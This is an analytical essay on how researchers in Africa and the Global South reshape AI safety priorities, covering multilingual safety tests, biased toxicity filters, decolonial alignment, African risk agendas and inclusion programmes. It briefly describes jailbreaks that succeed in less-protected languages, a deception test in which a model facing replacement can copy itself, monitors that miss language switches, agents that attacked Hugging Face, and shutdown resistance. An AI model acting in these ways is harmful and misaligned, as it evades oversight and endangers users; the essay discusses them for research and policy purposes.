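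The gap was largest for jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. At least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages. Differences in the amount and quality of safety training in each language seem a simpler explanation for these weaknesses than colonial history. Japan was a colonial power, so colonial history would not easily explain why Japanese shared a weakness with Kiswahili.

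Human annotators also caught errors that the automatic grader, a third language model, missed. Its ratings differed from theirs on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. Most often, the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the grader marked it as safe because of the warning. Local knowledge also helped in smaller ways. Canada's team found that a request meant to test respect for copyright did not work there, because T. S. Eliot's poems had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

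Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They used one run per language, few annotators and prompts that often still read like translations. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) goes beyond translation with a benchmark built around Southeast Asian cultures, and finds that models still handle risks that depend on cultural context poorly.

A smaller and more recent experiment gives a cleaner comparison. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put 75 harmful requests to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 out of 375 (9.3 per cent) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If it had been failing at that rate in English, the chance of seeing no failures in 75 requests would have been less than one in a thousand. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because a small automatic grader labelled the answers, and the government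 test shows how badly such graders can misjudge some languages.

These findings matter even to someone who cares only about catastrophe. If a model refuses to explain in English how to make a nerve agent but will explain it in Yoruba, anyone with a translation program can get the answer. The model's safeguards are therefore only as strong as they are in its least protected language. Regardless of one's views about empire, this is a strong argument for including speakers of more languages.

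It also doesn't require those people to choose the questions. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined who did what in three joint tests by government institutes. In the multilingual test, Kenya's institute annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili, while Singapore wrote the annotation guide and ran the models. In a later test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Kenyan researchers therefore chose some of the risks tested, which is closer to what critics mean by helping to set the agenda, though the tasks came from a government institute rather than from scholars of colonialism.

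### When a safety measure does the harm

Some research on race is about the safety measures themselves. Silva and Oduro list papers on toxicity filters, "detoxification" (training a model to avoid offensive language) and alignment training. All of these papers found that the measure harmed some users, most of all speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, spoken by many Black Americans.

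A toxicity filter learns from examples that people have labelled. If the labellers don't know a dialect and mark friendly remarks in it as abuse, the filter learns to treat the dialect as a sign of abuse. If a company then used the filter to choose a chatbot's training text, that text would contain less of the dialect, and the chatbot might understand it less well.

An average error rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 harmless messages, 950 in standard English and 50 in African American English. It wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the first group (19 messages) and 20 per cent of the second (10 messages). The overall error rate is only 2.9 per cent, but a harmless message in African American English is ten times as likely to be blocked as one in standard English. Reporting the two rates separately would reveal the problem with almost no extra work, provided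 that someone had collected messages in the dialect.

Safety researchers have little reason to resist this addition. A filter is supposed to block harmful messages and let harmless ones through, so it fails when it blocks harmless ones. Silva and Oduro object that researchers describe these failures as matters of ethics, which suggests that the people who build safety measures may not see the failures as their problem. However, several of the papers appeared at large general conferences such as AAAI and ACL, where safety researchers also publish, so the results were available to them.

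Sociolinguists and Black researchers clearly have relevant knowledge. Postcolonial scholars could help explain why institutions came to treat one dialect as correct and another as defective, but an engineer could repair the filter without that history. The history would be more useful for predicting where the same failure will occur next, such as in creoles that schools once punished children for speaking.

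### Evidence from people and systems in use

Silva and Oduro also recorded the kinds of methods and evidence each paper used. A paper could count in more than one row of this table.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers (%) | Ethics papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8 | 68.5 |
| Human studies | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Data from participants | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| Systems in use | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Audits | 0.4 | 4.9 |

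Like safety researchers, ethics researchers rely mostly on automated metrics, but they are about nine times as likely to use data from participants. Among papers that name Black communities, 21 per cent use participant data and 19 per cent study deployed systems.

Automated metrics can miss faults like the one in the American health care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. The algorithm could have done well on a benchmark that measured how accurately it predicted costs. To find the fault, researchers had to compare the scores it gave patients with how ill they were.

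Evidence of this kind is also useful for studying catastrophic risk. METR's investigators learned how OpenAI's agents had organised their attack on Hugging Face by studying what the agents had done and written. Few people would call that investigation a study of ethics. But researchers can't collect such evidence about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so safety researchers will always depend more on artificial tests than people who study hiring or policing do.

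Recruiting members of the public as testers is a cheaper step, and one American exercise did this on a fairly large scale. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people joined the exercise, which was open to any adult resident, in autumn 2024. Participants tried to make one system give harmful advice about food, another invent travel plans and a third reveal the endings of films. Kennedy and colleagues argue that red teams inside AI companies are too uniform and tend to use the developer's own list of harms. Their exercise addressed the first problem better than the second, because the public supplied the attacks but a government programme had chosen the scenarios. The film scenario also had little to do with catastrophic risk.

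### Whose values does alignment use?

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), Kush Varshney, an engineer at IBM, proposes a change to alignment itself. He accuses AI companies of "moral absolutism", meaning that they treat their own idea of right and wrong as correct for everybody. He argues that colonial rulers replaced the moral traditions of the people they governed, and that companies repeat this when they train a model on one set of values and send it around the world.

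Varshney finds the assumption in the methods as well as in the values. In one common method, a company pays people to choose the better of two answers and trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. Varshney says the contractors who run this work can withhold pay from labellers who don't apply the company's standards, which keeps the labellers' own beliefs out of their choices. In another method, a second model judges answers using a written list of principles called a "constitution". The principles are the same everywhere, and the communities that will use the model have no chance to challenge them.

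Varshney sets four requirements for a better approach. Developers should be able to retrain a model to fit their users' values. Those values should come from the communities concerned, and no one should assume that they are universal. The methods should accept values that people express through stories or art as well as through commands. Finally, the communities should be able to afford all this. He illustrates the last point with a story from the *Mahabharata*, in which a tribal boy, Ekalavya, teaches himself archery in front of a statue of a royal instructor. The instructor demands the boy's right thumb as his fee, and Ekalavya can no longer use what he has learned.

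Jacaranda Health, an organisation working in East Africa, has done something close to what Varshney wants. It further trained Meta's open model Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kiswahili, and trained it to answer questions about health and farming. It could not have done this with a closed model.

Varshney draws a moral framework from Hindu philosophy, which distinguishes duties that everyone shares from duties that depend on context. Everyone has a duty not to harm others, but a soldier in battle may have to kill. Everyone also has a duty to tell the truth, but in Varshney's example a doctor may lie to spare a patient a dangerous shock. An AI company could in principle use the same division, with a few fixed prohibitions and many adjustable values.

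Varshney discusses two serious objections to his choice of tradition. Hindu society has oppressed Dalits, the groups below the caste hierarchy, and Hindu nationalists have used decolonial language to justify attacks on Muslims. He replies that Hinduism can be separated from caste, and he calls the nationalists' argument a perversion of decolonial theory. The first reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because by his own account a person's particular duties depend partly on their station, and caste is a system of stations. A Dalit woman who uses a chatbot might prefer a universal rule against discrimination to a local rule her neighbours had agreed on.

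Varshney's demand for open models conflicts more directly with AI safety. Anyone who can retrain a model to respect local customs can also train it to drop its prohibitions, including the few that nearly everyone shares. Varshney cites an argument that open models add negligible danger, and he regards resisting "paternalistic" warnings about them as part of decolonisation. The argument was easier to accept for the models of 2023 than it is for agents that can break into a company's computer systems. A developer might instead let communities adjust a closed model within limits, but Varshney rejects this as superficial because the company still sets the limits.

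His remedy also falls short of his argument, because open models give power to application developers, who may or may not consult the people they serve. His third requirement is more original than his first. Companies mostly give models explicit instructions, and a tradition that teaches through stories may contain moral knowledge that instructions leave out. Researchers could test this by training one model on rules and another on stories from the same community, then asking members of that community which model behaved better in new situations. Of all the additions here, this one depends most on knowledge of a non-Western tradition.

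### Research that would change little

In interpretability, a researcher's background should matter little. If a pattern inside a model makes it lie, researchers in Accra and San Francisco should both be able to find that pattern and switch it off. Background should also matter little in tests for deception. A team might tell a model that it will be replaced as the operator of a computer system, leave it a way to copy itself elsewhere, and later ask it what it did. Knowledge of colonial history might suggest another scenario, but it probably wouldn't change how anyone judged whether the model had lied.

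Narrowly technical alignment research is also less affected than Varshney's argument may suggest. If companies can't reliably make a model follow any values, they can't make it follow Ghanaian ones either. So a community that wants to choose a model's values needs the technical work to succeed.

Critics can partly answer that a method can be sound even if researchers apply it to a narrow range of problems. Only 2 per cent of interpretability papers in Silva and Oduro's count mentioned harm to people. Yet one of the two safety papers that discussed race substantially was an interpretability study, which applied its method to bias in image generators. The same tools could show whether a model internally treats a user's dialect as a sign of low intelligence even when its answers are polite.

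Language matters even in tests for deception. In the joint multilingual exercise, models sometimes switched languages mid-answer. Companies that use one AI system to monitor another for deception would need a monitor that works in every language the other system can use, and automatic graders have already performed poorly in Telugu. This work needs linguists and native speakers, but they don't have to accept postcolonial theory to do it.

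Silva and Oduro also argue that companies' safety frameworks influence what researchers measure. Most AI companies' frontier safety frameworks set no level of racial discrimination at which the company must act. NVIDIA's is an exception, since it requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's also covers discriminatory results. Companies build tests for the dangers in their frameworks, and researchers can more easily get funding for work on those tests and publish it. On this view, adding discrimination to the frameworks would not change a test for deception, but it would change how researchers divide their time.

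The conference count suggests that safety researchers can prioritize both discrimination and catastrophe. It includes 761 safety papers on interpretability and 14 on scheming and deception. If a small number of researchers changed topic, the field could produce more tests both in Yoruba and for scheming.

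## How researchers in Africa and elsewhere in the Global South would reorder the risks

Adding Yoruba to a safety test makes an existing research agenda work in more places. Researchers in Africa and elsewhere in the Global South have also written their own agendas, which rank the risks differently. These agendas give more space to jobs, elections, war and dependence on foreign companies, but they differ on how much attention to give to AI systems that escape human control.

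### An African list of risks

One of the most detailed agendas, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), comes from 25 researchers and practitioners, most of them at African institutions. It uses three headings from the International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Many of the cases under these headings are more about what governments and companies do with AI than about what the models can do.

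Under malicious use, these researchers begin with surveillance. Police in Uganda say facial recognition cameras have helped them track down more than 836 suspects, and activists there fear the government will use the cameras against its opponents. In Ghana, fraudsters use deepfakes to pose as a victim's relatives and steal mobile money. Other cases have less to do with AI. During the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, conspiracy theories led people to attack health workers, before anyone could produce convincing fakes cheaply. The attacks show how much damage disinformation can do, but we can't tell from them whether AI would add much to it.

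The malfunctions are mostly failures of reliability and fairness. A diagnostic tool may stop working in a power cut, or give poor advice because its developers trained it mainly on European and American data.

The main systemic risk is to jobs. Several English-speaking African countries have spent a decade attracting call centres and other outsourced office work. In Ghana, this work adds about $200 million to the economy. Chatbots can now do some of it, and the African telecoms company MTN already uses one to handle customers' questions. If firms in rich countries automate such work at home, African countries could lose a recent route to development.

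The environmental cases are weaker. Segun and colleagues point out that the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, some of which ends up in Accra, but they don't estimate how much of it came from AI. Most of it was presumably household appliances, phones and televisions.

Segun and colleagues' list of risks has no section on biological weapons or on systems that escape human control, though the International AI Safety Report covers both. One heading includes the words "loss of control", but the text below it is about drones that kill civilians and about militants who might capture AI-enabled weapons. Their definition of AI safety includes existential risk, so they don't dismiss the larger danger. They may reasonably expect the well-funded institutes elsewhere to study it. They also want an African institute to test the most advanced models, which would give African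 governments a way to check what those institutes report.

### The five-point plan and its progress

Using the Global Index on Responsible AI, Segun and colleagues found that only 11 of the 41 African countries measured (26.8 per cent) showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. A country counted if it had a government framework, a government action or an initiative by a non-state actor, so a charity's work could be enough even if the government had done nothing. Only Kenya had all three, and part of its evidence was a plan calling for a future strategy to make AI safe.

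The index's data run from November 2021 to November 2023, so they miss South Africa's 2024 policy framework, which has a provisional section on safety. But South Africa withdrew a later draft policy in April 2026 because it contained AI-generated references, according to iAfrica's *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026).

The agenda ends with a five-point plan:

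1. Governments base AI policy on human rights and involve the communities it affects.
2. An African AI Safety Institute tests models and studies risks on the continent.
3. Schools, universities and civil society groups teach people about AI and its dangers.
4. An early-warning system looks for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
5. The African Union holds a forum every year for at least a decade, where its members also bargain collectively with technology companies.

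Collective bargaining might get countries better terms from large AI companies, which safety research cannot do. A small country has little to offer these companies or withhold from them, but 55 countries acting together would have more.

Several new institutions could do part of the proposed institute's work. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun and Adams work, launched an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* lists the British foreign office and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) as funders of the programme behind the hub. The same programme paid for the agenda, and one of the agenda's authors works at IDRC. This funding leaves a project that emphasises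 African sovereignty dependent on two foreign governments, though it doesn't make the research wrong.

The hub joins a network of laboratories at public universities, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*, so it is a research centre without a regulator's powers. In Eswatini, the national standards authority and AICE Africa have set up a centre to train auditors and regulators. The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* describes the centre's testing laboratory as a proposal. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* that Rwanda approved the agency in June 2026. Such an agency may promote AI as well as check it, so its creation isn't necessarily progress on safety.

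A shortage of computing power will limit what any of these researchers can test. Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, according to Segun and colleagues. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* puts the price of one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, at 75 per cent of Kenya's annual GDP per person. That figure seems far too low, since the chip has typically sold for about $10,000 and Kenya's GDP per person is around $2,000.

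### Planning for more capable systems

Eight months before the agenda appeared, Cecil Abungu, a doctoral student at Cambridge and one of its 25 authors, co-wrote a paper that gives future AI systems much more attention. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) consider systems that could do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they thought might arrive within five to ten years. They ask how such systems would affect countries with weak institutions, frequent armed conflict and economies that rely on cheap labour.

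The paper identifies six dangers: a harsher economy, more destructive wars, longer-lasting dictatorships, manipulation on a new scale, further subordination of local cultures, and mass death caused by misaligned systems. It explains how existing weaknesses would make several of these worse. For example, poverty might not keep advanced weapons out of a civil war, because foreign powers often supply them. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have all been accused of arming sides in Sudan. A dictator who sends soldiers against a crowd also risks that they will refuse to shoot, and machines he could control would reduce that risk.

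AI risk researchers already study autonomous weapons, permanent dictatorship and misalignment. Abungu and colleagues add a claim about who would suffer most and two dangers that the usual list of catastrophes leaves out, one to the economy and one to culture. They discuss extinction last, though they don't say that the order is a ranking. They add that extinction would conflict with the care for future generations found in many communities' traditions, but the only example they cite is from southern Africa.

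They doubt that national laws can do much. People can use private networks to get around a ban on a foreign model, and the data centres that run it may be abroad. They therefore want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press companies and Western states while the technology is still in development. Abungu had defended the idea that such countries could have influence in an earlier paper, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*

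Tombe and Kilungu, in *Priorities for Africa*, argue that global governance isn't enough and that Africa needs stronger national and regional responses. The right level of governance depends on the risk, since Kenya can stop its own police from using a camera system but cannot inspect a training run in California.

Regulators in the Global South had also done more than Abungu and colleagues thought. The researchers knew of none that had investigated the use of AI, but in July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the order only after the company agreed to changes. Brazil's market is large enough for it to do this alone, but a country with a small market, such as Eswatini, would probably need a coalition.

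This paper's writers are closer to the existing field than most of those behind the African agenda. Abungu is affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Marie Victoire Iradukunda was a fellow with an AI safety group at Harvard, and a third author works at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Their list may resemble the usual one because they have absorbed the field's assumptions, or because they know the technical research and worry about misalignment as a result.

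### Agendas from other regions

Work that covers the Global South as a whole also tends to emphasise economics and power. *AI and the Global South* (2026), by South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, focuses on labour, industry and digital development, and recommends rules that each country can adapt to its needs. Okolo and Raji (2026) want reforms to global AI governance, a redistribution of resources and meaningful participation for what they call the Majority World.

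Governments in Asia have a similar emphasis. India's national AI guidelines of November 2025 include "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles. The AI governance guide that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted in 2024 lists six risks of generative AI, including false answers, deepfakes and copyright infringement, but not loss of control.

At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, delegates from several regions asked who defines safety. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, reports that a Pakistani delegate objected to a few countries and companies writing the standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks. That is a persuasive explanation of how a harm could go unnoticed. If nobody in a country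 has the computers or the money to measure how often a medical chatbot fails there, those failures won't appear in an international assessment, even if a diverse panel writes it.

Liz Orembo, of the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa, distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when institutions put it to use. A model could pass every test for deception and still harm a patient because nobody had tested its medical translations in her language. A welfare office could use an accurate model but give people no way to appeal against its decisions, a mistake that tests of the model alone would miss. Orembo's distinction is useful for this reason. But she also calls deployment risks existential because of the slow harm they do, though harms such as a refused loan don't threaten humanity's future.

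Marine Ragnet, a New York University researcher profiled by the Future of Life Institute, suggests that the two kinds of risk are connected. During fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, Ragnet saw governments and aid organisations come to depend on AI systems they couldn't audit, and each new system made the next one harder to refuse. If the same happens with more powerful AI, a country could lose the ability to refuse it well before any system tries to escape human control. This is one researcher's account of a research interest, with no figures on how often such dependence has become irreversible.

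### What African governments emphasise

Critics sometimes speak as if including the Global South would strengthen AI safety by adding neglected harms to the agenda. Government documents complicate that expectation. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, collected 35 speeches, press releases and other statements made between 2023 and 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union. They also read strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union. (Their introduction says twelve countries, but their table lists thirteen.)

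The researchers read every document in full and scored it by hand because they thought the collection was too small and varied for automated text analysis. They rated each strategy on its tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and level of detail. They also sorted governments' public statements into three groups. "Development champions" present AI mainly as a source of growth, "governance advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine ambitious development plans with serious attention to risk.

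All 14 strategies scored high for development. For safety, two scored high, five medium-high, one medium and six low. The summit statements showed a similar pattern, with four development champions, three strategic balancers and four governance advocates. Ethiopia was a development champion, and its prime minister said "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Its written strategy still scored medium-high for safety, so a leader's summit statement can differ from what officials write.

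These scores suggest that about half the strategies take safety fairly seriously. Iluobe and Selvan are more worried about which dangers the strategies cover. They found that governments mostly discussed "proximate" dangers, which are near-term ones such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime. Governments almost never discussed "structural" dangers, which include a few companies or states gaining too much power, weaker democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

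The evidence for that finding is thin. It consists of only about three statements per government, all from occasions when AI was the main subject, and Iluobe and Selvan left some material out because of language difficulties. They don't report having a second person score the documents to check that the results matched. Their tables also combine proximate and structural safety in a single rating, so readers can't see how often each came up.

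One of Iluobe and Selvan's own examples, Kenya's strategy, counts against the strongest version of the claim, that governments ignore structural risks entirely. The strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of technology platforms, both of which fit their definition of structural risk. They also scored only African governments, so European or Asian strategies might look much the same. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that African governments aren't unusual in putting adoption first.

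However, the proposed funding, like the documents, favors adoption over governance. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme hope to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 to spread AI and create as many as 40 million jobs, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank, UNDP and Partners Launch the Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). The policy report that iAfrica covers proposes a five-year, $200 million fund for AI governance in Africa. If both reached their targets, annual spending on adoption would be roughly 25 times that on governance. Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs AAI* likewise describes an African AI summit where officials spoke mostly about practical uses in areas such as health, farming and education.

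A government with too few hospitals and unreliable electricity may reasonably treat AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan answer that disinformation and job losses are already happening, and that countries which wait may find the rules and infrastructure hard to change. The current harms are a good reason to act on proximate dangers, but not a reason to fund research on misalignment. The argument about waiting is more relevant to structural dangers, though it leaves open what an African government could achieve by acting early.

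They also offer a political explanation. Deepfakes have identifiable victims, sometimes politicians, and lawmakers can start from existing laws, while a future concentration of power has no identifiable victims yet.

### Scholars, governments and the people affected

This table compares the three sets of priorities with the usual list of catastrophic risks, on which biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are prominent. "Rises" means a risk gets more emphasis than it does on that list. None of the documents ranks risks numerically, so the entries are approximate.

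| Risk | Segun and colleagues | Abungu and colleagues | African governments, according to Iluobe and Selvan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs and industries | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Disinformation and manipulation | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Dependence on foreign companies | Rises | Rises | Stays |
| Surveillance and dictatorship | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Cyberattacks | Stays | Stays | Stays |
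| Biological weapons | Falls | Stays | Falls |
| Loss of control | Falls | Stays | Falls |

Scholars and governments differ most over surveillance and dictatorship, perhaps because the government itself may be the danger. Iluobe and Selvan count surveillance as a proximate risk, but it isn't among those they found governments discussing most. If organisers of an international project ask Uganda's government about facial recognition, they will probably hear about the suspects its police have caught, and would have to ask activists separately about the danger to political opponents.

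Communities can disagree with officials and researchers. A government may welcome a data centre for the investment, while farmers nearby worry about the water it uses. A scholar who writes about the loss of African sovereignty may want local companies to replace foreign ones, but a call centre worker may care more about keeping her job than about who owns the chatbot that threatens it.

Giving African governments more influence over the international agenda would probably bring more money for adoption, skills and infrastructure, and little for research on scheming. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility this century might therefore want specialists to keep control of the agenda. But if people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, they keep that right when their priorities differ from the specialists'. It is less clear that their governments can exercise the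 right for them, since, as Segun and colleagues note, many African leaders have little record of tolerating opposition.

Work on everyday systems and work on more advanced ones may conflict less in practice, because staff who learn to check the former can go on to check the latter, as Kenya's government institute did in the joint tests. Priorities also vary across Africa, and an average for the continent would hide that Morocco scored high for safety in both its strategy and its public statements.

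### What the public thinks

Surveys of the public don't show a simple divide between rich and poor countries. Ipsos found in 2023 that 54 per cent of people across 31 countries thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 per cent were nervous about them. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, report that nervousness was highest in mainly English-speaking countries and lowest in Japan, South Korea and eastern Europe, none of which are in the Global South. Abungu and colleagues cite another 2023 study, which found that people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in the Global North did.

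Jecker and colleagues take such optimism as a sign that AI ethics' heavy emphasis on preventing harm may be a Western bias. Abungu and colleagues think it makes people easier to manipulate, because someone who trusts a chatbot is more likely to follow its advice. People may also be optimistic simply because they have seen AI help them and have not yet seen it do much damage.

Optimism about AI isn't universal in the Global South. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI, much like Americans, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Ipsos warns that its samples in countries such as India and South Africa are more urban and better educated than the general population. None of these results shows how people would rank extinction against losing a job. A farmer in Malawi might value a translation app and still oppose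 building machines that their makers can't switch off.

### Weighing present harms against extinction

Jecker and colleagues, who work at universities in the United States, Canada, Ghana and elsewhere, propose a "wide-angle lens" on AI. They want people to consider the risk of extinction from AI alongside threats to humanity that don't come from AI, the harms AI does now, and the large benefits it might bring, such as new antibiotics. They take the extinction risk seriously but object to considering it alone, especially when the people warning about it work for companies that profit from AI.

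Counting the benefits of AI matters a great deal for poorer countries. A hospital with no radiologist may gain far more from a program that reads scans than a hospital with ten, so delaying the program would harm its patients more. This example doesn't settle whether to delay a general system that can also break into computers, since developers could release the medical program separately. Jecker and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that it may be impossible in practice to know in advance which research is dangerous.

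They also argue that the response to AI should be proportionate to the response to other extreme dangers, including nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections. They assume, without defending the claim, that each of these is at least as likely as AI to become an existential threat. Without that assumption, the argument would support very different priorities. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten, a hundred times his figure for climate change. His estimates may be badly wrong, but anyone who accepts them could use the same principle to demand much more work on AI.

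The main complaint among researchers in the Global South is that talk of extinction diverts attention from harm happening now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence about newspaper readers in two rich countries, but it doesn't show whether talk of extinction diverts funders' limited money or ministers' limited time.

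Jecker and colleagues also look to African ethics for an alternative to utilitarianism. They say ubuntu, an ethic that values people's relationships, allows some partiality towards family and community, and so towards people alive now. But they also cite the philosopher Kevin Behrens, who finds in African thought a sense of community that includes past and future generations. Abungu and colleagues appeal to a similar tradition to explain why extinction would be so bad. Like Western philosophy, African philosophy can therefore support either a focus on present harms or a strong concern about extinction.

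Taking a broad view of AI risk doesn't determine how much weight each kind of risk should get. Sometimes this won't matter, because one measure can address several risks. An agency with the power to shut down an unfair credit-scoring system could use that power against a dangerous AI agent too. But a laboratory in Cape Town with enough money for one project might have to choose between testing medical translation in Hausa and testing whether a model resists shutdown. Its staff would need to judge how likely each failure is, how many people it would hurt, and whether anyone else is already doing the work.

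## Ways of including outside scholars, and how they fail

A laboratory in Cape Town can choose its own projects only if its funders allow it, and nobody elsewhere has to act on its findings. Marie-Therese Png, who had complained in 2019 about AI safety's narrow membership, later studied this problem in international AI policy. In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), Png borrows the phrase "paradox of participation" from research on development aid, which describes organisations that include more people while the same insiders keep control of the money, the agenda and the decisions. Png considers inclusion only a first step, and judges it by whether the people included gain any of that control.

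She proposes three roles for governments, researchers and activists in the Global South: challenging rules made without them, identifying which harms matter where they live, and offering other ways of governing AI, such as coalitions of developing countries. One of her examples of a challenge is a lawsuit by Kenyan rights groups, including the Nubian Rights Forum, against the government's digital identity scheme. In January 2020 Kenya's High Court ruled that the scheme could go ahead only under a proper legal framework. Unlike an adviser's recommendation, the ruling was binding on the government.

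Outsiders have mostly entered AI risk research through training programmes, seats on expert bodies, public consultation, and joint projects between safety and ethics researchers.

### Training and hiring

Programmes for people the field has overlooked work much like its other fellowships. Staff pick the applicants, experienced researchers mentor them, and the successful ones move on to existing organisations. Cecil Abungu leads one of the best-known African examples, the ILINA Program in Kenya. ILINA Program (2024) offered each of that year's fellows $3,500 and a mentor. A later appeal to donors, ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, asked for $12,000 a fellow to match what other AI risk fellowships pay. It was $79,950 short of its goal. ILINA says it has a "creditable record" of placing Africans in top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations, but the appeal gives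 no numbers.

ILINA's fellows have some choice of subject within a framework that its leaders set. The topics in ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* include preventing large biological attacks with AI, finding ways for Global South countries to influence AI development, and getting those countries' governments to worry more about existential risk. Critics of the field usually want the Global South to influence the researchers, not the reverse. But Abungu has argued for these priorities in his own work.

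Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE), which began in autumn 2025, makes a more explicit argument for changing who does the research. In its launch appeal, BASE says that safety teams with similar backgrounds risk making correlated errors about threats. Statistics supports part of this. Suppose ten equally accurate researchers estimate a risk, the variance of each one's error is 1, and any two researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.6. The variance of the group's average error is then:

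(10 + 10 × 9 × 0.6) ÷ 10² = 0.64

Adding ten more researchers whose errors are equally correlated with everyone else's lowers this only to 0.62. Adding ten equally accurate people whose errors are unrelated to anyone else's instead lowers it to (64 + 10) ÷ 20², or about 0.19.

It is hard to train newcomers without teaching them to make the same errors as the field's existing researchers. BASE's fellowship starts with four weeks of standard material, including the ARENA course that many other safety researchers take, and it aims to send graduates on to fellowships such as MATS. Fellows need this training to get hired, but it may also teach them the assumptions that BASE hopes they will question. One early result suggests that this doesn't always happen. *Whose Safety?*, which Mírian Silva worked on mostly during a BASE fellowship, attacks the field's definition of safety.

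Money is the more immediate problem. Within about two months of starting, BASE had received more than 400 expressions of interest in its fellowship and over 50 applications from mentors. It sought $350,950 for its first six months and hoped that at least 60 per cent of fellows would go on to jobs, internships or further fellowships. According to its later appeal, *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, BASE raised about $15,000 in twelve months, including $10,000 from Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and advises BASE. It still trained 20 fellows in its first cohort. The $15,000 would have covered about a tenth of the stipends in the original budget, so much of the work was presumably unpaid. For its next two courses, BASE has budgeted $8,800 in stipends for 40 people, or $220 each.

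A programme in Cape Town had more to spend, about $20,500 a fellow including accommodation, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Its aims include shaping an African research agenda. Holding it in South Africa also helps people who would struggle to get a visa for Britain or the United States. The first round ended in April with ten fellows, whose mentors came from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto, MIT and similar institutions, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Mentors have a lot of influence over what a beginner studies in three months, so an African agenda will probably depend on these fellows becoming mentors.

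That requires jobs in Africa. If the best graduates can find work only in London or San Francisco, the programmes will diversify the field, but Africa will lose its trained researchers. This is one reason for the African safety institute in Segun and colleagues' five-point plan.

### Seats on expert bodies

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the most inclusive selection rules of the bodies that assess AI risk. The General Assembly created the 40-seat panel in August 2025. The Secretary-General had to propose a list of members balanced by region and gender, with no more than two people of any one nationality or from any one institution. Americans can therefore hold at most 5 per cent of the seats, far below their share of AI safety researchers. More than 2,600 people applied. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States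 and Paraguay against.

The panel's members serve as individuals and assess evidence, but they don't recommend policies. Governments also restricted the panel to non-military uses of AI before any members were appointed. A member from Sudan who thought autonomous weapons were the greatest danger to her country could not have made them part of the panel's work.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs at the British government's request, has a different structure. Its first full edition, in January 2025, listed 96 contributors. Bengio and 30 others wrote it, 32 senior advisers commented, and an advisory panel had 33 members, nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. Three of the countries were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three were Latin American (Brazil, Chile and Mexico). Most of the writers worked in North America or Europe. Going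 by names and public profiles, roughly a third of all contributors were women, compared with about a quarter of the nominees.

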